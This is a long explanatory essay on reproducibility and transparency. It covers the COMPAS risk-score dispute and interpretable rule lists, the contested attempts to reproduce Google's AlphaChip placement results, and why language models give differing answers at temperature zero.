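|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, but scored medium or high | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Rearrested, but scored low | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
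| Scored medium or high, and rearrested | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe relied on comparisons like the one in the third row, where a medium or high score means nearly the same thing for both groups. In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant "unequivocally rejects" the charge of bias.

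Both sides read the table correctly. When one group has a higher rearrest rate, a score that means the same for both groups will generally have different error rates in each. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in group A are rearrested and 400 of 1,000 in group B. In each group, a score flags 72% of the people who will be rearrested, and 60% of the people it flags are rearrested. In group A it flags 600 people, 240 of them wrongly, which is 48% of the 500 who are not rearrested. In group B it flags 480 people, 192 of them wrongly, which is 32% of the 600 who are not rearrested.

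Publishing the formula would not have settled this part of the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about which errors a fair score should equalise. ProPublica also made a claim about the formula itself that the data could not settle. After adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later arrests, it found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, a result that depends on how COMPAS uses age.

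### Recovering the age term

In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) tried to reconstruct part of the formula. They reasoned that the subscales should add nothing to the score of a first-time offender with no other risk factors, leaving only the effect of age. Such people should have the lowest scores for their age. If you plot everyone's unrounded score against age, the bottom edge of the points should therefore trace the age term, which should be a straight line according to the manual.

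The relationship between age and COMPAS score was nonlinear. For the general score, each extra year lowered it by about 0.056 points up to age 33, but by only 0.021 points after 50.

ProPublica had sorted defendants into three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. The median age was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants, so both medians fell in the middle band. On the reconstructed curve, those six years account for a difference of about 0.34 points. In a regression that treats 27 and 33 as the same age, that difference shows up in the effects of other variables, and race is an obvious candidate in these data.

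Northpointe replied that the manual's formula was an informal description, and that a practitioners' guide was no place to discuss transformations of the variables. In their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker point out that the manual prints the formula as an equation. They also acknowledge that they could find the flaws in ProPublica's analysis only because ProPublica had published its data and code.

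They then subtracted the age term from the general score and tried to predict the rest from criminal history, with and without race. The typical error of their best model was 0.521 points without race and 0.506 with it. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

The test is probably not sensitive enough to support that. If the scores of two equally large groups differed by 0.25 points on average among people with the same record, adding group membership to the model would only reduce a typical error from 0.521 to about 0.506. On the reconstructed curve, 0.25 points corresponds to an age difference of more than four years, and it could easily move some people from low to medium risk.

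Such a gap could come from the questionnaire. The researchers had all four items on criminal involvement, but none of the 12 on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse. If Black defendants in Broward County were more often out of work, their scores could be higher even though race is not an input. Anyone with the answers and the formula could check this directly.

The missing inputs also made it hard to tell whether individual scores were wrong. One man was listed with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including armed robbery, but had the lowest possible score for violence. Rudin and colleagues thought such a score should be impossible unless someone had entered the wrong data or left some out. But the listed record may have belonged to someone else. In a sample of 400 cases, ProPublica found that it had matched 3.75% of people with the wrong criminal records. At that rate, about 270 of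 the 7,214 people in the data would have someone else's record.

### Loomis, Rodríguez and the answers they could check

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge cited the score when ruling out probation. Loomis appealed, arguing that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of a secret formula.

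He lost in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The court pointed out that his report listed 21 questions with their answers, such as his 12 previous arrests, and that he could have corrected any that were wrong. It did put limits on the score. Judges may not treat it as the deciding factor, and the report that contains it must warn them that:

- the company keeps the weighting of the factors secret
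- nobody has validated the score on Wisconsin's population
- some studies have asked whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk
- the score needs constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

These warnings give a judge reasons for caution but no way to work out how far off a particular score might be. Loomis petitioned the US Supreme Court, which declined to take the case in 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*).

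Glenn Rodríguez found a wrong answer on his COMPAS form, but only after a parole board had denied him parole. According to Rudin and colleagues, he could not get the decision changed because he couldn't show that the error had affected his score. To show this, he needed the formula, or at least someone willing to rerun the program with the correct answer. The Wisconsin court's argument that a defendant can check the inputs is therefore incomplete.

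Northpointe says every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables and scoring logic. That access doesn't help a defendant unless the agency shares the information. By the time of the 2020 rejoinder, the company was trying to patent the model, and a patent would make it public.

### Three rules learned from the same records

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, asked whether a model simple enough to read could predict as well as COMPAS. They wrote an algorithm called CORELS and ran it on ProPublica's data. It produced this list, in which "yes" means a new arrest within two years and "priors" are previous offences:

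```
if age is 18–20 and sex is male:        predict yes
else if age is 21–23 and priors are 2–3: predict yes
else if priors are more than 3:          predict yes
else:                                    predict no
```

The first rule that fits a person decides the prediction. A 22-year-old man with two priors is too old for the first rule but fits the second, so the prediction is yes. If he were 24, it would be no.

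Suppose a 41-year-old woman's file shows four prior offences. The third rule applies, and the prediction is yes. If one of those offences belongs to another woman with the same name and date of birth, she has only three, no rule fits her, and the prediction changes to no. She can prove in a few seconds that the error changed the prediction, which Rodríguez could not do.

Even a list this short has more than one version. The 2020 rejoinder quotes one from CORELS with age bands of 19–20 and 21–22. For an 18-year-old man with no priors, the first version predicts yes and the second predicts no, so a reviewer would still need to know which version a court had used.

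### What CORELS proves

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of:

```
share of people predicted wrongly + (penalty × number of rules)
```

The comparison with COMPAS used a penalty of 0.005 for each rule, so an extra rule has to reduce the error by more than half a percentage point, or more than 35 predictions in a dataset of 7,000 people. Without the penalty, the algorithm could keep adding rules that fit a handful of people by chance.

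There are far too many possible lists to test one by one, so CORELS discards whole groups of them at once. Suppose the best list so far has a value of 0.350, and the first two rules of another list give wrong predictions for 34.5% of everyone in the data. Later rules apply only to people the first two didn't cover, so they can't correct those mistakes. Every list that starts with this pair must have a value of at least 0.345 + 0.010 = 0.355, so CORELS can discard them all without testing them. Once it has tested or discarded every list, the best one found is optimal. On the paper's datasets, CORELS usually found that list within seconds and took about ten minutes to prove that no other list was better.

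The proof covers only lists made from conditions that the researchers supplied in advance, judged on the training data with the chosen penalty. A different penalty or set of age bands could make a different list optimal. The proof doesn't establish how the list will perform on new defendants, or whether the arrest records are right. Angelino and colleagues call the result a certificate of optimality, but confirming it takes longer than checking the factors of a number. The straightforward way to confirm it is to repeat the search, which anyone can do because the code and data are public.

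### Accuracy in Broward County

To test predictions on people the algorithm had not seen, the researchers split the data into ten parts. They trained CORELS on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every part. The lists were right for 66.5% of people on average and COMPAS for 66.0%. Accuracy varied by about two percentage points from part to part, so the half-point difference means little. Other machine-learning methods, including some that produce models too complicated to read, did no better. Lists that used only age and priors had similar accuracy.

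None of these models was very accurate. In ProPublica's table, predicting "no" for everyone would have been right 55% of the time.

The comparison also favoured CORELS because it learned from Broward County's records, while COMPAS was not built for that county. In its 2018 statement, equivant made a similar objection to another simple model, arguing that the model's makers had probably developed and tested it on the same sample. Testing on held-out data can show that a model didn't just memorise its training data, but not that a rule list learned in Broward would work in Wisconsin. The company also took the equal accuracy as confirmation that COMPAS works, which may be right, but equal accuracy gives a court no reason to prefer the secret formula.

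The rule lists had much the same racial pattern of errors as COMPAS, but the likely reason was easy to find because the lists used only age, sex and prior offences. Black defendants in the data were younger on average and had more recorded offences (4.4 against 2.6). People can see what goes into such a score, even if they disagree about whether a court should use it.

Jails still use COMPAS. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a 2026 University of New Mexico study, reviews four years of its use in one county jail. It argues that such tools need continual revalidation because the people and conditions in a jail change. Jackson and Mendoza, who wrote Northpointe's reply to Rudin, did the previous validation there in 2020.

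### Explanations fitted afterwards

An alternative to replacing an opaque model is to explain it with a second, simpler one. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against this when the stakes are high. If the explanation always agreed with the original model, nobody would need the original. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong for some people, and a defendant can't tell whether he is one of them. An explanation can also match a model's outputs while relying on different inputs. Rudin says this happened with ProPublica's regression, which fitted the COMPAS scores well and gave race a large role.

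A popular kind of explanation uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among its players. Here they divide the credit for a model's prediction among its inputs. An analyst starts with a comparison person's inputs, switches them one at a time to the defendant's values, and notes how much the prediction changes at each step. An input's Shapley value is the average change it produces over every possible order of switching.

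Suppose a model predicts yes for anyone under 25 with two or more priors, and the defendant is 22 with two priors. If he is compared with a 40-year-old man with no priors, the prediction changes only when both age and priors are switched, so each gets half the credit. If the comparison person is 23 with no priors, switching the age never changes the prediction, so priors get all the credit. Both explanations are correct for the same defendant and model, so a reader needs to know who the comparison person was.

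Researchers are still working out how to judge such explanations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) audits the benchmarks for Shapley methods in high-stakes settings from users' point of view.

Rudin's argument is strongest where a simple model predicts as well as a black box, as in Broward County. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019), a review of the field, notes that making a model easier to understand sometimes makes it less accurate. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) doubts that high-stakes decisions ever need a black box. That seems too strong for tasks such as reading a medical scan, where the input is millions of pixels and nobody has a short list of rules that works. A hospital might reasonably choose the more accurate system and focus on testing it.

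### Simple models and bad data

A readable model can still be trained on bad records. Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that ProPublica applied its two-year cutoff to people who were not rearrested but did not apply it properly to those who were. As a result, the dataset included about 1,000 too many rearrested people, which raised the apparent rearrest rate from 36% to 45%. By then, other researchers had been using the dataset for three years.

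The error has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates in ProPublica's table, but it could change a rule list. CORELS predicts whatever happened to the majority of the people a rule covers. Suppose 55 of 100 people covered by a rule were rearrested according to the flawed data, so the rule predicts yes. If the surplus is spread evenly, only about 38 of those 55 belong in the data. With about 38 people rearrested and 45 not, the rule should predict no. Nobody could discover this by reading the list or the proof that it is optimal.

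Simple scores also depend on someone entering the right facts. A transparent score used in California had only nine factors, but a clerical error made one defendant's criminal history look much shorter than it was. The court released him, and he killed a bystander before his trial.

Fewer inputs leave less room for mistakes. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 75% of COMPAS questionnaires with 137 answers would contain at least one error, and about 40% would contain two or more. Rudin and colleagues exaggerate when they suggest that, at this error rate, almost every questionnaire could contain several wrong entries. The chance of at least one error is 23% for the 26 answers behind the violence score and 3% for a list that uses age, sex and priors.

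### Whether people notice a transparent model's mistakes

People who can follow a model may still fail to notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested this in experiments with about 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some could see how the model calculated its price, while others saw only the result. The model used either two inputs or eight.

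People who saw the workings of the two-input model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. The transparent models also made people worse at correcting large mistakes, which occurred on unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded people and distracted them from the odd feature.

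The participants were not experts, and their job was to estimate prices, not look for faults. A statistician with a week to examine a rule list is in a better position to find them. A judge reading a score with a full docket may be closer to the participants, as were the French law students who certified a tax program with a reversed comparison in it. Publishing a model helps mainly when someone has the job of looking for errors and the time to do it.

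### What Europe requires a company to explain

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people in her position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A court in Vienna thought this should include at least her data and the mathematical formula behind the score, according to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law.

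The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation. The court suggested telling her how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a company could say that it would have accepted her if its records had shown two years at her current address instead of five months.

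An explanation like that would have helped Rodríguez, who needed to know whether one answer had made a difference. It also avoids some of Rudin's objection, since the company can produce it by rerunning the real model with one input changed. The customer still has to trust that the company ran the model honestly, whereas with a short rule list she could check the result herself.

The ruling also limits trade secrecy. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law can't give trade secrets a blanket exemption from disclosure. The Wisconsin court, by contrast, let Northpointe keep its formula secret and required a warning to judges. The GDPR would not have helped Loomis even in Europe, because a separate directive covers criminal justice.

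## Reproducing Google's chip-placement results

Anyone can rerun CORELS, but Google's chip-placement results have been much harder to reproduce. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (*Nature*, June 2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google reported that a learned system, now called AlphaChip, could lay out parts of a computer chip in under six hours, at least as well as engineers who took months. They offered the code on request, but most of the chip designs behind their results were confidential. Outside researchers have since tried to retrain or rebuild the system, and for years they and the Google team disagreed about whether those attempts were fair.

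### The task and the cost

A chip consists of dozens of blocks. Each block can hold a few hundred *macros*, which are large components such as memories, and millions of *standard cells*, which are tiny logic gates. The task is to decide where each macro goes in a block. A poor layout needs long wires, which slow signals down and use more power, or leaves some areas too crowded for the wires to get through.

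The true quality of a layout emerges only after commercial design software has placed the standard cells, routed the wires and calculated whether signals arrive on time. According to Mirhoseini and colleagues, engineers wait up to 72 hours for this. A learning system needs tens of thousands of examples, and even 10,000 evaluations of 72 hours each would take 82 years if run one after another. Google's system therefore learned from a *proxy cost*, a quick estimate of a layout's quality. With the settings that Google's engineers later recommended for the released code, the formula is:

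```
cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion
```

A lower cost means a better layout. To estimate the length of a wire, the program draws the smallest rectangle around the points the wire connects and adds the rectangle's width to its height. For points at (2, 3), (5, 9) and (7, 4), the rectangle is 5 wide and 6 high, so the estimate is 11 (the paper's formula adds 1 to each side). Density measures how tightly the components are packed, and congestion measures how full of wires the busiest areas would be. One human layout of Ariane, a public processor design, scored 0.093 for wirelength after scaling, 0.824 for density and 1.241 for congestion, which gives a cost of 1.126.

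### How the system learned

AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. It divides the block into a grid of about 30 rows and 30 columns, and a neural network places the macros one at a time, largest first. A simpler method then places clusters of standard cells, treating the wires as springs that pull connected parts together. The program computes the score only after both steps. It then adjusts the network's weights to make the choices behind better-scoring layouts more likely, and the process repeats.

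Google first *pre-trained* the network for 48 hours on 20 blocks from its TPUs, the chips it makes for AI. It then *fine-tuned* the network for each new block, continuing the training on that block for up to six hours.

The *Nature* paper compared AlphaChip's layouts of five other TPU blocks with those by Google's engineers and by RePlAce, an academic program. AlphaChip's layouts had the smallest worst-case delay on all five blocks, but the engineers' had a smaller total delay than AlphaChip's on three, and RePlAce's used the least wire on three. Three of RePlAce's five layouts were unusable because they broke the limits on delay or congestion. RePlAce ran with its option for improving timing switched off.

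### The first rebuild

In January 2022 Google released code called Circuit Training. Chung-Kuan Cheng and Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego, led an outside attempt to reproduce the method. Kahng explains in *For the Record* that he had reviewed Google's paper for *Nature*. Communications of the ACM reported that he had also written an accompanying commentary, in which he said the results could "seem magical". But he and Cheng had helped create RePlAce, so they were not neutral.

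Google had supplied two important parts of the code, including the one that computes the cost, only as binaries, which a computer can run but people can't easily read. The San Diego team worked out what these parts did and rewrote them. The team couldn't repeat the pre-training, so it trained the network from scratch. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) presents the results. Human experts usually beat the rebuilt system, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023).

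The team also compared the rebuilt system with *simulated annealing*, a method from 1983. Annealing starts with any layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every change that improves the layout's score. At first it also accepts many changes that worsen the score slightly, which helps it escape from mediocre layouts, but it accepts fewer of these as it goes on. *Updates Spark Uproar*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that in the San Diego tests the rebuilt system took 32.31 hours, annealing took 12.5 hours and a commercial program from Cadence took 0.05 hours, or three minutes.

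On September 20, 2023, *Nature* warned readers that the paper's performance claims "have been called into question" and said it was investigating. The next day it retracted Kahng's commentary because he had changed his mind about the work.

Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, combined the San Diego results with an unpublished study from inside Google in a November 2024 critique in Communications of the ACM. He concluded that Google's method produced worse layouts than human designers, annealing and commercial software, and was also slower. Markov works for Synopsys, a competitor, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*.

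### Google's reply

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, argued that the San Diego team had not tested their method at all. They had four main objections:

- The team left out pre-training. Goldie and colleagues compared this to judging AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, by a version that had never seen a game of Go.
- It used too little computing power. It had 26 collectors (processes that try out layouts and report the results) instead of 512, and 8 graphics processors instead of 16.
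- It stopped training too early on the four designs for which it had published full training curves.
- It used designs for old manufacturing processes, of 45 and 12 nanometres, while Google's blocks were below 7.

They also attacked Markov's other source, a Google study. His critique did not disclose that he had co-written the study, and a committee at Google had found that its experiments did not support its conclusions. By 2026 the publisher of Communications of the ACM had attached an expression of concern to Markov's article while it investigated the article's content and disclosures.

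Goldie and colleagues maintained that even the weakened version in the San Diego study had beaten RePlAce. Patrick Madden, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, told Communications of the ACM that the rebuilt system needed 35% more wire than RePlAce on average across 18 chips. Goldie and colleagues were referring to the six cases in the main table of the San Diego paper, and RePlAce had produced no result on two of them. Because there was no agreed set of test designs, each side could cite a comparison that favored it.

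Google's own evidence came from its TPU chips. Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium. In May 2020, Google engineers judged layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing who or what had made them. AlphaChip won 13 to 4 against one commercial program and 15 to 1 against another, with the rest tied. Google said its software licences prevented it from publishing such comparisons in full.

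Using the layouts in real products shows they were good enough to manufacture, but not that another program would have done worse. The blind comparison is better evidence, but an outside expert can't repeat it without the blocks and can't even learn which programs lost.

### A second test with Google's weights

In August 2024 Google released the weights of a network pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks, so outsiders could finally fine-tune a pre-trained AlphaChip. The San Diego team repeated its study with these weights, raising the number of collectors to 256, training for twice the recommended time and adding 7-nanometre designs. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, reports the results. A peer-reviewed engineering journal accepted the paper in December 2025.

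The team first had to show that it was running AlphaChip properly. Google had published a cost of 0.787 for its 7-nanometre version of Ariane. The team got lower costs, 0.772 from scratch and 0.761 with Google's weights. It still used eight graphics processors, but Google researchers had recommended that set-up in a 2022 paper and said that extra collectors only made training faster. These results largely answer the objection about computing power, at least for a design of Ariane's size.

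The next table shows the results for BlackParrot, a larger processor with 220 macros, in an open 7-nanometre research process from Arizona State University and the chip company Arm. Total lateness is the sum of the signal delays beyond the required arrival times at the circuit's end points.

| Layout by | Wire (m) | Total lateness (ns) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 11.4 | 2,044 | 55.9 |
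| AlphaChip, Google's weights | 8.9 | 1,449 | 58.3 |
| Simulated annealing | 7.3 | 425 | 9.8 |
| RePlAce | 6.7 | 590 | 0.2 |
| Cadence | 6.1 | 240 | 0.65 |
| Human experts | 6.5 | 357 | under 12 |

Google was right that pre-training matters, since its pre-trained weights reduced wirelength by 22%, but AlphaChip still came last in the comparison. At the cloud prices that Cheng and colleagues quote, fine-tuning AlphaChip would cost about $1,900 and running simulated annealing about $31.

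BlackParrot was one of the designs that AlphaChip placed less well. The team tested three processors in three manufacturing processes, nine cases in all. Cadence's program used the least wire in eight of them. Annealing reached the lowest proxy cost in six, and AlphaChip in the other three. The paper also reports that AlphaChip with Google's weights had less total lateness than annealing in six cases, though its results table seems to support five at most.

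Google had objected in 2023 that the commercial program was newer than AlphaChip, so Cheng and colleagues ran the program's 2019 version on Ariane in the research process. Its layout used 0.88 metres of wire, compared with 1.01 metres for AlphaChip with Google's weights.

Pre-training made the biggest difference on a 532-macro block that the team built by joining four copies of Ariane. Training failed in three attempts from scratch but succeeded when it started from Google's pre-trained weights. The successful run took 189 hours, and annealing found a slightly better layout in 10 hours.

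Defenders of AlphaChip could still object that these weights come from TPU blocks, which may have little in common with BlackParrot. The team pre-trained its own network on altered copies of Ariane, but this gave worse costs on Ariane than Google's weights did. The team also left out a newer AlphaChip option that places the standard cells with a better program, because it wanted to test the method in the *Nature* paper. Its conclusions therefore may not apply to the system Google uses today.

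### A low cost does not guarantee a good chip

On BlackParrot, the layout produced by annealing had a proxy cost of 0.808, and the human layout had a much worse 1.186. But the human layout used less wire and had less total lateness. To see how often the proxy cost is misleading, Cheng and colleagues took 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane, all with proxy costs below 1.0, and ran each through the full commercial software.

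Kendall's rank correlation measures how well a layout's cost agrees with each result by comparing layouts in pairs. It is 1 if the lower-cost layout is better in every pair and 0 if it is better in only half. The correlation was 0.402 for wire length, so the lower-cost layout used less wire in about 70% of pairs. It was 0.090 for total lateness, so the lower-cost layout was better in about 55% of pairs, only slightly more than chance would give.

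Goldie and colleagues had objected that a similar experiment in the 2023 study covered only one old design and left out layouts with a cost above 0.9, which excluded most of that study's own results. Leaving out bad layouts tends to weaken a correlation, but engineers choose a final layout from among good ones, so the weak correlation there is a practical problem. Goldie and colleagues also pointed out that AI systems often learn from a rough signal, as language models do by predicting the next word. That is a fair defence of training on the proxy cost, but not of using it to decide which method makes better chips.

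*How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) notes that good placement also depends on factors such as power delivery. It favours learning the score itself from layouts by human experts.

### What an outside team needs

The dispute lasted so long partly because outsiders received the ingredients years apart, and some never arrived.

| Ingredient | When outsiders got it | Dispute that the gap prolonged |
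|---|---|---|
| Code | January 2022, two parts only as binaries | whether the rebuild matched Google's method |
| Training data | never (20 confidential TPU blocks) | whether pre-training works as described |
| Starting weights | August 2024 | whether the 2023 test was fair |
| Settings | 2022 for Ariane, a pre-training recipe by February 2025 | whether the team trained the network properly |
| Random seeds | with the code, but they don't fix the result | whether a difference between layouts is luck |
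| Computing budget | June 2021, with different advice in 2022 | whether the team used enough |
| Agreed test cases | one Google design in 2022, a wider San Diego set by 2025 | whether the designs were representative |

The released code did not fully match the *Nature* paper. In the paper, the network's input includes connections that pass through other components, whereas the code uses only direct ones. The paper also gives congestion and density a weight of 0.01 each in the cost, while the code uses 0.5 for congestion and, by default, 1.0 for density. The weights may differ because the terms are on different scales, but a team working from the paper alone would have had to guess what the code does.

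The weights are also a poor substitute for the training data, because outsiders can start from them but can't check how Google produced them. Markov suspected that test blocks had leaked into the training set. Google denies this, and no outsider can settle it without both sets of blocks. Cheng and colleagues tried Google's pre-training method on variants of a design with 324 macros. It worked with three or four variants but failed with five or seven, although Google had used 20 different blocks.

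Two AlphaChip training runs with the same seed on the same machine could end differently, one with a usable network and the other with none, even though fixing the seed, the starting value for a program's random numbers, should make a run repeatable. Total lateness ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds across nine successful runs on Ariane, three for each of three seeds. A paper that reported only one run could therefore make the method look several times better or worse than another paper did.

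The San Diego team had a similar problem. It can't recreate the exact inputs of its 2023 study because the program that groups standard cells into clusters doesn't accept a seed. Goldie and colleagues had asked more than ten times for the team's *netlists*, the lists of components and connections, without success. The team has since published its test designs and made the clustering repeatable. Its annealing program now gives identical layouts for the same seed, and other researchers, including one of the journal's reviewers, have replicated the annealing results.

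### Settled points and the confidential blocks

The accusation that AlphaChip owed part of its success to another program has mostly faded. Before training, Google's method used approximate positions from commercial software to help form the clusters, which the *Nature* paper had not made clear. The 2023 study found that this could shorten the wires by up to 10%, which supported the accusation. Google then tested one TPU block without those positions and found that the results were no worse. The San Diego team also found no benefit from them in its second study, which used a newer version of the code and a different design.

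The second study also found that leaving out pre-training had hurt AlphaChip in 2023, but that restoring it did not make AlphaChip better overall than annealing, Cadence's program or human experts. This settles the argument about the missing pre-training, at least for the public designs. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published outside reproduction of the original claims.

*Nature* judged the paper more favourably. Its investigation ended in April 2024 and found "little that actually needs correcting", according to an editor's message quoted by Goldie and colleagues. In September the journal removed its warning and published an addendum with more detail about the method. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* announced the addendum and the release of AlphaChip's weights. *Nature*'s finding is evidence against misconduct, but it doesn't let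 outsiders repeat the comparison on the five TPU blocks. AlphaChip may have beaten Google's engineers on those blocks in 2021, even though it loses to other methods on public designs.

Google could test the broader claim without releasing the blocks or any more code by running the best current version of its method on the San Diego designs and publishing the layouts. Anyone with a licence for the commercial software could then measure the wire length and delays without knowing how the layouts were made. In 2024, Communications of the ACM asked Google for results on public benchmarks and did not get them.

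## Why a language model can answer the same question differently

Two training runs of Google's AlphaChip could end differently even with the same random seed. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give different answers to the same question even after training, when their weights no longer change. An outside expert who wants to repeat an answer also needs the same model to be available, but companies often change or withdraw the models they host.

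### One token at a time

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It uses the text so far to score every token in its vocabulary, and software turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Chatbots normally pick each token at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns to the possible next tokens, so their answers to the same question are expected to vary. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so the same question should always get the same answer. Random choices should also be repeatable if the software starts its random number generator from the same seed.

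Hosted models often give different answers to the same question even at temperature 0. *LLM-Testing*, an October 2026 blog post by the German consultancy trendig, reports that OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini gave 30 different answers in 100 calls at temperature 0 with a fixed seed.

### How rounding changes a sum

Language models mostly calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. The order of addition can therefore change a sum:

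```
(1e20 - 1e20) + 0.1   =  0.1
1e20 + (-1e20 + 0.1)  =  0
```

Here 1e20 means 1 followed by 20 zeros. In the second line, the computer first adds 0.1 to a number so large that the 0.1 is lost in rounding.

Rounding differences usually have a tiny effect on a model's scores, but they matter when two tokens are almost tied. Suppose the scores are 14.312 for "Queens" and 14.311 for "New". A rounding difference can reverse their order, and the model then continues a different text.

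In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that the steps that produce a language model's answer normally add numbers in a fixed order, even though the thousands of parallel calculations on a graphics processor (GPU) can finish in an unpredictable order. A GPU that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times, for example, gets exactly the same result each time. The unpredictable finishing order is therefore mostly not the cause of the variation in answers, although many engineers had blamed it.

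That order depends on how many requests the server is handling. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a *batch*. If the batch is large, each core of the GPU can do a whole sum for one request. If it is small, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and then add the subtotals. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4:

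```
one core:   1,000 + 4 = 1,004, rounded to 1,000
            (the same happens with the other two 4s)
            total: 1,000

two cores:  1,000 + 4 = 1,004, rounded to 1,000
            4 + 4 = 8
            1,000 + 8 = 1,008, rounded to 1,010
            total: 1,010
```

The server would give the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests. But users can't see or control what other people are asking at the same moment, so the answers seem to them to vary for no reason.

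### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

To measure the effect, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times on Qwen3-235B, a model with published weights. Each run used temperature 0 and generated 1,000 tokens. The runs produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times, so two runs picked at random would have matched less than 8% of the time.

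All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, after Feynman's date of birth, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, so the difference would matter little to a reader. Small differences can matter more in models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, rounding differences in early tokens can change such a model's line of reasoning and affect its accuracy.

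The fix was to make the order of addition independent of the batch. The usual software might divide a sum of 1,000 numbers into four groups of 250 or two groups of 500, depending on how many cores are free. The new version always uses groups of 256, with the remaining 232 in a last group. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

The fix made the server slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the standard software.

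### Tools that offer determinism

Two widely used open-source programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted this approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's version. Riley's *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software behind its own services, in October 2026. DeepInfer's features include batch-invariant calculation and deterministic sampling, according to Lane's *The Decoder Only Pours Part Of The Bedrock* (2026). Anyone with suitable hardware can use these tools on a model with published weights, but a customer of a hosted model can't turn them on unless the provider offers the option.

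Providers have a financial reason not to make a model's answers deterministic. *LLM-42* (2026) found that if one request in a batch needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use slower calculations, and the server's output fell by 56%. It proposes generating text with the faster calculations and then checking it. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a standard size, so that the faster software adds numbers in the same order each time.

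Caching can also cause variation. Servers commonly save their calculations for text they have already processed, such as a long set of instructions at the start of every request, and reuse them. Patodiya (2026), in *Same Request, Different Answer*, tested this on 80 tasks in which a model used software tools over several steps. The requests ran one at a time, so other users could not affect them. Turning the cache on changed the model's sequence of steps in 36% of tasks, and in 75% when the model's weights had been rounded to four bits each to save memory (*quantization*). With the cache off, none of 800 repeated runs differed.

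*Vosti* (2026) argues that a provider that wants repeatable answers has to control the whole serving system, including the cache and the program that schedules requests. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same model, prompt and software can also give different outputs on different GPUs. To repeat an answer exactly, an expert would need to know which GPU produced it and what was in the cache, and a chatbot's customer normally sees neither.

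### Models that change or disappear

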